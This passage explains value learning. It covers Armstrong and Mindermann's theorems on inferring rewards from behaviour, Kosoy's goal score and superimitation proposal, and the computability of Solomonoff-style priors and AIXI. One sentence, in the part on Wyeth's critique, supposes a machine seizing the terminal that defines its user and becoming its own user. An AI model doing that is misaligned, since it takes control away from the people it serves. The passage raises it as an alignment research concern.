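No-free-lunch theorems like this one usually don't apply to a learner that prefers simple hypotheses. A learner that treats all continuations of 0101010101 as equally likely cannot predict the next digit, but one that prefers short programs will predict 0. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether simplicity would also favour the sleepy tea drinker over stranger explanations, using three pairs that fit any behaviour. The table shows these pairs for the drinks example, along with the plausible pair and its negative.

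| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Picks the best drink in the afternoon, but takes coffee in the morning | Tea 2, coffee 1, water 0 |
| Indifferent | Takes coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for coffee in the morning or tea in the afternoon, otherwise 0 |
| Reversed | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for coffee in the morning or tea in the afternoon, otherwise 0 |
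| Plausible, negated | Changes the sign of every reward, then acts like the plausible planner | Tea −2, coffee −1, water 0 |

All five pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, but they imply very different actions for an assistant. Under the indifferent pair, nothing the assistant does matters. Under the greedy pair, the person never makes a mistake, so the assistant should bring them coffee every morning. Under the reversed pair, it should bring anything except what they usually take, and under the negated pair, it should always bring water.

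To compare the pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a short program can run the planner on the reward function and recover the policy:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1$$

The indifferent pair, in turn, is only slightly more complex than the policy. Its planner is the policy with an added instruction to ignore the input, and its reward function is zero. Writing $p_\pi$ for this planner,

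$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2$$

Together, these inequalities put the indifferent pair within $c_1 + c_2$ bits of the simplest pair that fits. The greedy and reversed pairs are also close to the simplest, because a short program can turn the policy into a reward for following it. If a person's policy takes a billion bits to describe and the extra instructions take a few hundred, all three pairs are nearly as simple as possible.

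The negated pair is a separate problem. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that changes the sign of the reward function before applying $p$, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Adding instructions to change the sign in two places turns a program for the original pair into one for the negated pair. The same instructions turn a program for the negated pair into one for the original, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant $c$, which does not depend on how complicated the person is.

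Even a constant of a few bits can shift a simplicity prior's odds considerably, but the shift won't necessarily favour the true pair. A program that picks the lowest number is about as short as one that picks the highest, and −2 takes about as much space as 2. More data cannot change the odds, because both pairs make the same predictions. An assistant that gave both pairs equal weight would assign every drink an expected value of zero.

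### What is proved and what is argued

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and some languages would make these results false. For example, a language could represent the true pair by the single digit 0 and require an enormous program for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define a $c$-reasonable language as one where the operations that build the degenerate and negated pairs add at most $c$ bits. They call a language reasonable if $c$ seems intuitively low. Deciding what counts as low is a judgement, though a mild one, since the operations take only a few lines in ordinary programming languages.

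| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour | Theorem |
| Every policy risks half the greatest regret | Theorem |
| The three degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Theorem, given a reasonable language |
| Negating a pair hardly changes its complexity | Theorem, given a reasonable language |
| The pair that people would find reasonable is not among the simplest | Conjecture |

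Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out how much detail a realistic planner must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to reproduce such differences. The degenerate pairs contain no comparable detail, because the person makes no mistakes under the indifferent and greedy pairs and always makes the worst possible choice under the reversed one.

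This argument is incomplete, since a short program might work out all those details from the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the behaviour does not determine which actions count as mistakes. Judgements about this differ between cultures and individuals, and even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so choosing a single answer takes extra information. They also note that nobody has found a simple method after thousands of years of thought about human rationality, though they do not treat this as proof.

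The conjecture could still be false. If the brain stores values in one place and makes plans in another, the shortest program for someone's behaviour might contain both parts, and the true pair would then be about as simple as any other. But the two theorems about simplicity would still hold, so the learner would have to divide its confidence among the true pair, its negative and the three useless pairs.

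### Counting computation time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A bounded learner would need a measure that also counts computation, so it matters whether the useless pairs remain simple under such a measure. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two:

$$Kt(p,R) = \min_{\alpha_p,\,\alpha_R}\big[\ell(\alpha_p)+\ell(\alpha_R)+\log t\big]$$

$$KT(p,R) = \min_{\alpha_p,\,\alpha_R}\big[\ell(\alpha_p)+\ell(\alpha_R)+t\big]$$

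Here $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_R$ are programs for the planner and the reward function, $\ell$ is the length of a program, and $t$ is the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function.

The indifferent pair does well on both measures. Its planner never evaluates the reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair seems to need more computation. Its reward function has to compute what the person would do to determine whether a drink earns a reward, and the greedy planner repeats this for every drink. With 50 drinks, it simulates the person 50 times instead of once. That adds only about 5.6 bits to $Kt$, but if one simulation takes a million steps, it adds 49 million to $KT$.

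Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this extra computation by letting the planner read the reward function's program. The planner first checks whether the program has the form "simulate the person, then return 1 if the action matches". If so, it simulates the person once and takes that action. Otherwise it searches for the highest reward as usual, so its output is always the same as it would be without the check. The proof is only a sketch, and for the greedy and reversed pairs it depends on planners that can read programs. The indifferent pair doesn't need such a planner, and two changes of sign take almost no time.

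Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as a person who is indifferent in the morning and greedy in the afternoon. No complexity measure that Armstrong and Mindermann considered picks out the plausible pair.

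### Asking the person

A person can also explain their own behaviour. If the coffee drinker says "I'd rather have tea, but I'm half asleep in the mornings", that may seem to separate what they want from how they err.

But speaking is also behaviour, so a full policy includes what the person would say in reply to any question, and each of the degenerate pairs can reproduce those replies. Under the indifferent pair, for example, the person says they prefer tea but has no preference. To learn from the answer, the assistant must assume that what people say about their values has some connection to those values.

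The Bradley–Terry model makes such an assumption by taking $\beta$ to be positive, which means that people tend to choose what they value. If $\beta$ were negative, the same answers would imply the opposite ranking of the drinks. This is the same ambiguity as in the negated pair, and the one Hosseini and colleagues described for hostile judges. Few people would object to the assumption, but no set of answers could confirm it.

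Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation alone cannot establish. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a learner given a small set of them could infer the rest from data.

In *Reward learning summary* (2017), Armstrong suggests using people's opinions about their own values and rationality as one source of normative assumptions, which would let a learner find better pairs. He also warns that human values would remain partly undefined, changeable and open to manipulation, and that settling them would be more like defining them than discovering them. If he is right, the values a learner arrives at will depend partly on how it asks people about them.

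### Looking inside, and easy goal inference

A learner could also study how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and his confident play may have convinced her that he has the one hand that beats hers. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and calling is rational under both.

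Alice's reasoning would distinguish the two cases. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The theorem about behaviour does not cover evidence about her reasoning. But brain activity is not labelled, so someone still has to decide which activity represents Alice's estimate of her chance of winning.

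Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped to develop RLHF, had made a related argument about what he called the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. The problem is "easy" because neither data nor computation is limited, but Christiano argued that nobody knows how to solve it.

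The usual approach models behaviour as the pursuit of a goal plus some pattern of mistakes. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table of the person's behaviour already predicts everything. A learner that aims to do better than the person has to know which entries in the table are mistakes, and predictive accuracy does not identify them. Christiano's argument is informal, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved part of the same conclusion. The difficulty would remain even if the learner were not bounded.

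One commenter on Armstrong's summary proposed a prior that gives more weight to planners that earn a higher average reward across randomly chosen simple reward functions. Suppose each of three drinks has a random value between 0 and 1. A planner that picks the best drink earns 0.75 on average, one that ignores the values earns 0.5, and one that picks the worst earns 0.25. The prior therefore counts against the indifferent and reversed planners, but it gives the greedy planner the top score, so it still allows the explanation in which the person never makes a mistake.

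### Scoring a goal by how hard it is to match

Vanessa Kosoy has made the main attempt to define a person's goals precisely enough for a program to infer them. She told the interviewer Will Petillo that she wants a mathematical definition of an agent that covers both humans and machines, partly to formalise value learning. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function.

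Kosoy's idea is that a utility function $U$ explains a policy well if $U$ is simple and few other policies do as well by it. She considers several closely related versions, and it is an open question whether they agree. The version based on random programs gives each utility function the score

$$\mathrm{score}(U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[V_U(\pi') \ge V_U(\pi)\big] - K(U)$$

where $V_U(\pi)$ is the expected utility of the person's policy and $\pi'$ is the policy of a randomly generated program. As in the universal prior, shorter programs are more likely to come up. If one random program in 1,024 does as well as the person, the first term is 10 bits. The best explanation is the utility function with the highest score, and that score also measures how much the policy resembles an agent's. A fuller version infers the person's beliefs at the same time.

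This example uses invented figures and approximate scores to show how the degenerate pairs fare. Suppose a person's true values take 1,000 bits to describe, their policy takes 5,000, and one random program in $2^{3000}$ satisfies those values as well as the person does.

| Utility function | First term | $K(U)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Indifferent: everything is worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
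| Greedy: a reward for doing exactly what the person does | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Reversed: a penalty for doing exactly what the person does | 0 | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| True values, negated | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The indifferent pair gains nothing, because every program does equally well when everything is worth 0. The greedy pair gains 5,000 bits because only a copy of the person does as well, but describing its reward also takes 5,000 bits. The person does very badly by the reversed and negated utility functions, and almost any random program does at least as well. The score therefore separates a person's values from their negatives, which simplicity alone cannot do.

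Kosoy's proposal separates what people want from how they err by adding one general assumption, that people are good at getting what they want, instead of a list of human biases. The assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so their theorem still stands.

The score is less helpful with ordinary mistakes. Suppose a person who prefers tea chooses coffee in the morning because they are sleepy. A utility function could treat this mistake as a preference by adding a liking for morning coffee to the person's true values. If this exception takes 20 bits to describe, the complexity penalty rises by about 20. But a random program must now also choose coffee in the morning to do as well as the person, which makes success rarer by a factor of roughly $2^{20}$, so the first term also rises by about 20. On this rough calculation, the two changes cancel, and the score hardly distinguishes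 the mistake from a real liking for morning coffee.

There is also a problem with the 3,000 bits in the first row. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that programs that explicitly search for the best action can be very short. Consider a program that contains $U$ and a search routine of $c$ bits. Its length is about $K(U) + c$, so it comes up at random with probability of about $2^{-(K(U)+c)}$. If it does at least as well by $U$ as the person does, then

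$$\mathrm{score}(U) \le K(U) + c - K(U) = c$$

With unlimited time, an exhaustive search would serve a person's values better than the person does. The person's true values would then score only slightly higher than the useless alternatives. Kosoy accepts this objection and regards the unbounded score as a toy model. She replies that a realistic version should count computation time, which would exclude slow searches. Nobody has yet shown that human values would score highly on such a version.

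A related measure is easier to compute. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. It gives algorithms for when the utility function is known and for when it belongs to a given class.

### From a score to superimitation

Kosoy uses the score in a larger proposal called superimitation, in which a machine receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. A superimitator would work out what the person wanted from the morning coffee and find a better way to get it, whereas ordinary imitation would only copy the coffee drinking.

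She called an earlier version PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. In 2023 it became physicalist superimitation, and she has since renamed it computational superimitation (COSI). For each hypothesis about the universe, the machine would do the following:

1. Find all the agents, using a measure like the score above.
2. Identify the user as the agent in close two-way contact with the machine when it starts, and discard the hypothesis if there is no such agent or more than one.
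3. Infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. It would imitate only the user as they were before it started, which is meant to remove any reason to change the user.

These steps specify a goal, but Kosoy does not yet have a practical algorithm for pursuing it. She hopes a feasible program can approximate the specification without working through every hypothesis, as some learning algorithms already do in small problems. In 2023 she described the whole proposal as informal.

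Even an ideal agent's behaviour may not identify its utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI follows the same policy under two different utility functions, those functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. A reader asked whether the utility function could be altered slightly in places that the best policy never reaches. Kosoy now notes in the post that the conjecture is false as stated, though another version might be true.

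Kosoy also notes that the machine is likely to infer a person's utility function accurately only if the person is an almost perfect agent, which leaves little room to help them. There is more room to help a less perfect agent, but errors in the inferred utility function may cancel the benefit. She suggests giving the machine an advantage that does not depend on the person's mistakes, such as faster hardware.

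### Could anyone check the answer?

Some years before the 2023 post, Kosoy discussed an early form of the plan online with Jessica Taylor and Christiano. Taylor doubted that anyone could test it. Designers can check a program's predictions of what people will do against what happens, but they have no such check on the values a program extracts, so they would have to get the psychology right on the first attempt.

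Kosoy agreed that testing would be very hard. She suggested using a powerful mathematical program to work out how the inferred utility function ranks a few simple, fully specified scenarios. People could then check whether the rankings made sense. The function could still give terrible results in more complicated scenarios, but she thought simple tests would be more convincing if there were also principled reasons to trust the definition.

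She did not think the designers needed to do all the psychology themselves. She argued that if thousands of brilliant people studied a cooperative alien species for generations, they would probably come to understand its values, and could then do the same with a second and third species. This process would resemble discovering physical laws, which Solomonoff's theory describes mathematically. The analogy is weakest at the point Taylor raised, because physicists can test a proposed law against new observations, while the aliens' values would remain a matter of interpretation.

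Christiano questioned whether there was a definite answer to what a person wants. He did not think his own behaviour fitted any ranking of outcomes. A person might consist of several processes with different preferences, or have preferences that change over time, and what they wanted after reflection might depend on how the reflection went. As a test case, he asked what the method would conclude about a committee.

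Kosoy replied that if a committee reaches an efficient compromise, where no other choice would make one member better off without making another worse off, its choices maximise some weighted sum of the members' utilities. Suppose one flatmate values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, another values tea at 0 and coffee at 2, and they settle on coffee. Their choice maximises the weighted sum if the first flatmate has at most two thirds of the total weight. If hot chocolate is worth 3 to the first and 0 to the second, it beats coffee when the first has more than half the weight. An assistant that can make hot chocolate therefore can't tell from their choice of coffee whether it should. Kosoy acknowledged the related problem that a fair bargain over a few options may not remain fair when more become available.

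Christiano objected that this assumes the committee has already reached an efficient compromise, and few real committees have. Finding out what the members would agree on requires working out how they would deliberate. His own approach was to define the goal as whatever people would conclude after very long reflection, and to have the machine act on its best estimate of that.

Kosoy thought her method could take deliberation into account without specifying how people should deliberate. In her example, someone chooses a homeopathic pill when they have no time to think. When they have time to work out what a controlled trial implies, they sometimes choose a conventional pill. If the learner attributes the difference to limited reasoning, it can infer that the person wants whichever pill works. She admitted that a learner inferring both the goal and the limits on reasoning might overfit, and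 she had only an informal argument that a good definition would avoid this.

The exchange did not settle whether a person has values for a learner to recover. In the 2023 post, Kosoy compares human values to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers use successfully even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She adds that any discussion of whether a machine is good or safe presupposes that people have fairly well-defined values. That is a reason to look for a definition, but Christiano argued that several reasonable definitions could give different answers.

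In the most recent criticism, Wyeth's *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (May 2026) argues that every attempt so far to state exactly how a machine should relate to the person it serves appears misspecified. Humans do not perfectly match any mathematical object of manageable size. For instance, if a designer defines the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the machine could seize the terminal and become its own user.

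Wyeth thinks that assistance games, in which a machine helps a person without knowing their reward function, work well only if the person is perfectly rational or the designers can specify every departure from rationality. COSI relies on very different assumptions, which Wyeth says few people understand well enough to question. Wyeth is judging existing attempts and allows that a clean specification may exist. But it would be hard to recognise, and a machine far more intelligent than people could behave unpredictably if its specification were slightly wrong.

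Kosoy replied that she hopes to build such a machine on COSI or a successor, but only once the theory is much more developed. She wants to reduce its assumptions to a simple core, connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on scaled-down models. She would support a moratorium on advanced AI that also applied to her group. Without one, she would not wait for academic consensus.

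Tests on small models could address part of Taylor's concern. If researchers build an artificial agent with a known utility function and deliberate flaws in its reasoning, they can check whether the method recovers the function. They can't check this for humans, whose utility functions are unknown, so applying the method to people would still require assuming that human mistakes are similar enough to the flaws in the test agents.

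## Which priors can a computable learner hold?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems and Kosoy's score both measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, a length no computer can calculate. A value learner that runs on a real machine needs a prior it can evaluate, and every such prior excludes some people.

Suppose the assistant asks "tea or coffee?" every day and records 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. A hypothesis about the person assigns a probability to each answer, given all the earlier ones. A Bayesian learner needs these probabilities to update on the answers, although predicting someone's answers is not enough to establish what they want.

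### Solomonoff's prior

The universal prior gives a string of answers $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a general-purpose computer and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum covers the programs whose output begins with $x$, each cut off at the last bit $U$ had read when $U$ finished printing $x$. Some of these programs print $x$ and nothing more, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$. A function with missing probability like this is a semimeasure, and one with no missing probability is a measure.

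Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, explains why this prior predicts well. Up to a constant factor, $M$ is a weighted sum of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and the weight on semimeasure $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so every computable measure $\mu$ satisfies

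$$M(x) \ge c\,2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

for some constant $c > 0$. This property is known as dominance.

To see what dominance implies for prediction, one can score each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. As Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out, these losses add up over a whole string to $-\log_2 M(x)$. Dominance therefore gives

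$$-\log_2 M(x) - \big(-\log_2 \mu(x)\big) \le K(\mu) + c'$$

where $c'$ is another constant. If a person's pattern of answers takes 1,000 bits to describe, $M$ loses at most about 1,000 bits more than a predictor that knew the pattern from the start, however many questions the assistant asks.

Solomonoff also proved a bound on the error in the predicted probabilities:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + O(1)$$

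where $x_{<t}$ is the string of answers before day $t$. For the 1,000-bit person the right-hand side is about 347, ignoring the constant. The expected number of days on which the prediction is off by more than 0.1 is then at most $347/0.1^2$, or about 35,000. The bound doesn't reveal when those days will come.

### How close a program can get

A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below. It runs every program in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total once $p$ has printed $x$. The total never falls, and it approaches $M(x)$. A function that a program can approximate in this way is lower semicomputable. Nobody can tell how far the total is below $M(x)$, because a program that has not yet printed $x$ may do so later.

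To predict the next answer, the assistant needs the posterior $M(1 \mid x) = M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimates of $M(x1)$ and $M(x)$ never fall as the computation continues, but their ratio can rise or fall. If the estimate of $M(x1)$ stays at 0.02 while that of $M(x)$ rises from 0.04 to 0.05, the predicted probability of tea falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The posterior is only anytime computable, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no method can approach it from below.

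Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose some program could approach the posterior from below. A person could use it to find a number of days of tea after which $M$ gives another "tea" a probability above one half. Such a number exists, because "always tea" is a computable pattern and $M$ learns all of those. The person says "tea" for that many days, says "coffee" once, and then searches again. Their answers follow a program, so $M$ should learn to predict them, but it gives every "coffee" a probability below one half. This is a contradiction, so the program can't exist.

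AIXI, which must also choose actions, is not even anytime computable. Leike and Hutter attribute this to ties between equally valued actions and to the way AIXI treats futures that end.

If two actions have exactly the same value, AIXI can take either, but a program can't confirm that they are tied. Its estimates of the two values may keep overtaking each other, so its preliminary choice could switch back and forth forever.

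The usual definition of AIXI for an endless future also counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one drink gives a reward of 1 but the world ends after it, and another gives 0.1 and the world goes on with no further reward. AIXI takes the second drink. To apply this definition, a program would have to determine which futures go on forever, and it can't do that even in the limit.

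Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by counting every reward received and accepting any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Their program estimates each value to within $\varepsilon/2$ and picks the action with the highest estimate. This version is anytime computable, and $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero over time, but for some choices of $U$ the version is not computable. If an agent instead knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never ends, then a nearly optimal policy is computable, so the obstacle lies more in the prior than in planning.

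### A person who always gives the less likely answer

A computable learner cannot use $M$. A short argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable person, even if it is allowed to learn more slowly than $M$.

Let $P$ be any computable predictor. Each day, a contrarian runs $P$ on all their earlier answers, estimates the predicted probability of "tea" to within 0.01, and gives whichever answer the estimate makes less likely. (They use an estimate because confirming that the exact probability equals one half might take forever.) $P$ therefore assigns each actual answer a probability of at most 0.51. After $n$ days it has assigned the whole string of answers a probability of at most $0.51^n$, so its total log loss is at least $0.97n$ bits.

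The contrarian is computable, because they only run $P$ and follow a few extra instructions. A predictor that knew this would have no loss, so the regret of $P$ grows in proportion to the number of questions, and $P$ never learns to predict this person. A better predictor would learn to predict this contrarian, but there would be another contrarian that it never learns to predict.

Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Leike and Hutter use a similar argument to prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of $U$. Their environment gives no reward while the agent follows its own policy, and a reward of 1 at every step once it deviates. Allowing anytime computable priors does not help either, since Hutter proved that none of them dominates all the anytime computable measures.

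The contrarian must compute more than the predictor, because they run the predictor every day before they answer. If the assistant uses $10^{15}$ operations to make a prediction, the person must use at least as many. An assistant with far more computing power than the person could therefore learn to predict everyone with similar computing limits without contradicting the theorem. The exception is someone who can see the prediction. If the assistant pours the drink it expects them to choose, they can ask for the other one without running the predictor.

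### An anytime computable mixture

Sterkenburg notes that the most natural universal predictor would be a weighted average of all computable measures, with no semimeasures. Any such average with positive weights learns every computable person. But no program can list exactly the programs that compute measures, because it would have to verify that each one halts on every input.

Removing the unsuitable programs makes the problem harder. When Leike and Hutter removed from $M$ every program that eventually stops printing, the result was not even anytime computable for some choices of $U$. In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004), Hutter and Muchnik conjectured that a particular mixture of computable measures was not anytime computable. In August 2026, Cole Wyeth, Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter constructed an anytime computable mixture of computable measures.

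They repair the unsuitable programs instead of removing them. Treat the $i$-th program as if it described a person. When someone gives it a string of answers and a level of precision, it should return a narrow interval containing the probability that the person's answers begin with that string. At stage $t$, the construction does the following:

1. It puts a list of such queries to the program in a fixed order, allowing a limited number of steps that grows with $t$.
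2. It keeps each interval as a constraint, as long as some measure still satisfies all the constraints so far.
3. It stops at the first query that the program fails to answer in time, or whose answer conflicts with the others.
4. It picks one measure that satisfies the constraints by a fixed rule, such as giving as much probability as possible to the strings that come first in alphabetical order.

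As $t$ grows, these choices converge to a measure $\mu_i$. If the program computes a measure, every constraint is eventually included, and $\mu_i$ is that measure. Otherwise, the process stops adding constraints after finitely many, and the fixed rule determines the rest of $\mu_i$.

Suppose a program puts the probability of tea on the first day between 0.7 and 0.8, and the probability of tea on both of the first two days between 0.5 and 0.6, then runs forever on the third query. If tea is the first symbol in the alphabet, the rule gives "tea, tea" 0.6, "tea, coffee" 0.2 and an initial "coffee" 0.2. It gives tea probability 1 on every later day. This may describe a person poorly, but it is a computable measure, because someone could write a program containing the two constraints and the rule.

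The mixture is then

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

with positive weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Every computable measure appears in it at least once. At any stage, a program can calculate the current versions of the first $t$ measures and add them up, and these totals approach $\xi(x)$.

The mixture is not computable, as the contrarian guarantees, because no algorithm can always tell a stuck program from a slow one. A program that has produced no output for a billion steps may produce some on the next, and the new constraint may change $\mu_i$ considerably.

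Unlike Solomonoff's prior $M$, the mixture has no missing probability, so theories of agents such as AIXI would no longer have to deal with futures that end without warning. Hutter's 2005 paper already included an anytime computable measure that dominates everything $M$ dominates, but it was made by rescaling $M$ at each step, not by averaging computable measures. A version of the new mixture also converges to the right predictions on every sequence that is random by a standard definition, whereas some versions of $M$ fail on a few of these sequences.

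The mixture is not lower semicomputable. This matters little in practice, since a learner needs posteriors, and the posteriors of both priors are only anytime computable. The mixture also predicts less well than $M$ on some infinite sequences, and no constant bounds the difference. A class of proper measures seems the more natural choice for modeling a person who answers every question.

### What an approximation loses

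An assistant that has to serve a drink today must stop an anytime computation at some point and use the current estimate. If it stops by a computable rule, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and some contrarian defeats it. Sterkenburg concludes that every practical approximation loses the one property that made the ideal attractive. He adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of $U$, so the advice to approximate it gives very little guidance on what to build.

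Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measured how much the approximation matters. They consider a neural network trained on sequences from many sources, where each source comes up with a probability given by a prior $w$. Perfect training to minimise log loss would produce the Bayesian mixture for $w$, and if $w$ were universal this would be Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose that actual training produces a predictor whose expected log loss is within $\eta$ bits of the minimum. For a source $\mu$ with prior weight $w_\mu$, the total squared error is then at most of order

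$$\log\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning. The second can be enormous, and Li and Teng proved that it is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose one person's answers begin with a string with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, under the mixture. A predictor could toss a coin for the next 1,048 answers after that string and add at most 0.001 bits to its expected loss. A person whose answers were otherwise predictable would then get more than a thousand useless predictions.

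The extra error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over people in proportion to their prior weights. A value learner could therefore score very well in testing and still fail people with unusual preferences. Li and Teng also studied predictors that serve a different mix of people from the one in their training data. If no kind of person is more than $C$ times as common as in training, the average error is of order $\log C + C\eta$. Designers can thus protect an underrepresented group by including more of its members in the training data.

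### Priors that a program can compute

Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a speed prior, which gives less weight to data that take a long time to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant with a simple formula:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Taking a million steps lowers a program's weight as much as an extra 20 bits of length would. This is the same trade-off as in the measure $Kt$ that Armstrong and Mindermann considered.

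Dividing by time makes the prior computable. After $T$ steps, the programs that have not yet printed $x$ can together add at most $1/T$ to the total, so the computation can stop once this bound on the error is small enough. $M$ has no such bound, because a five-bit program could still add $2^{-5}$ after any length of time.

Filan and colleagues proved that their prior learns anyone whose answer probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the prior dominates such a person's measure up to a factor polynomial in the number of answers and their log loss. The extra log loss typically grows like the logarithm of the number of questions, whereas for $M$ it stays below a constant. The average extra loss per question still falls to zero.

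Computing the speed prior may take doubly exponential time, which is impractical. If it took $2^{2^n}$ steps for $n$ answers, ten answers would need about $10^{308}$ steps. For a person whose answers are computable in polynomial time, the time is only exponential. It can't be polynomial, because a contrarian could then run the speed prior and also finish in polynomial time, and the prior would have to learn to predict someone who always contradicts its predictions.

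*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) considers programs of a fixed length and stops each after $n^2$ steps. Each run is then fast, but the number of programs still doubles with each extra bit of length, and the predictions are not guaranteed to converge.

The most practical option is a finite list of $N$ candidates that each run quickly. With equal weights, Bayes' rule has a log loss at most $\log_2 N$ bits above that of the best candidate. For the $10^{50}$ candidate utility functions of the 50 household items, the bound is only 166 bits, but there are far too many candidates to update one by one. A learner with an infinite list could start with one candidate and add another each day. It would run in polynomial time if every candidate did, but a candidate that takes 100 bits to describe might not be added for $2^{100}$ days.

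A computable learner with an infinite list of hypotheses can't give them all equal weight either. Each hypothesis would need probability zero while the whole list had probability 1, which is possible only if probabilities need not add up over infinite lists. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that, on a broad class of spaces, no program can compute probabilities that fail to add up in this way.

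| Prior | People it can learn | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | Everyone computable | Posteriors anytime computable |
| Mixture of computable measures | Everyone computable | Posteriors anytime computable |
| Speed prior of Filan and colleagues | Those whose answer probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time | At most doubly exponential time, and not polynomial |
| Speed prior of Schmidhuber | Those whose answers follow a polynomial-time program exactly; unknown for random answers | Not polynomial, but with better upper bounds than the variant |
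| Finite list of $N$ fast candidates | Those on the list | About $N$ times the work for one candidate |

A bounded learner is limited to the last row or something like it, although a well-structured list may allow shortcuts, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Sterkenburg advises accepting that every computable learner makes restrictive assumptions and thinking hard about which ones suit the problem.

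### Utility functions over endless histories

A value learner also needs a prior over what people want, and computability restricts this prior too. Dewey's agent scores a whole history of events, which may never end. A program can read only the beginning of an endless history before it must output an estimate.

Suppose a program estimates a utility function to within $\varepsilon$ and halts after reading $H$ steps of a history. It prints the same number for every history with the same first $H$ steps, so the utilities of all those histories lie within $2\varepsilon$ of one another. Since this holds for any $\varepsilon$, events in the distant future can make only a small difference to utility. A utility function with this property is continuous, and discounted reward is an example. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after step 66 is worth less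 than 0.01 in total.

A wish that the tea never run out is not continuous. A history in which the tea lasts forever satisfies the wish, and one in which it runs out after a million years does not, but no program can distinguish the two histories using only their first thousand years.

If a utility function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, adapted here to a teapot. Suppose tea poured in minute $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$, and tea never poured is worth 0. Pouring in minute 10 is worth 0.9 and pouring in minute 100 is worth 0.99, so it is always better to wait another minute, but an assistant that always waits gets 0. This utility function is discontinuous because two histories can agree for arbitrarily long and still have utilities of nearly 1 and 0. An assistant that knows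 about the teapot can still do almost perfectly by choosing a late minute in advance. Wyeth and Hutter proved that a version of AIXI with any continuous utility function has an optimal policy.

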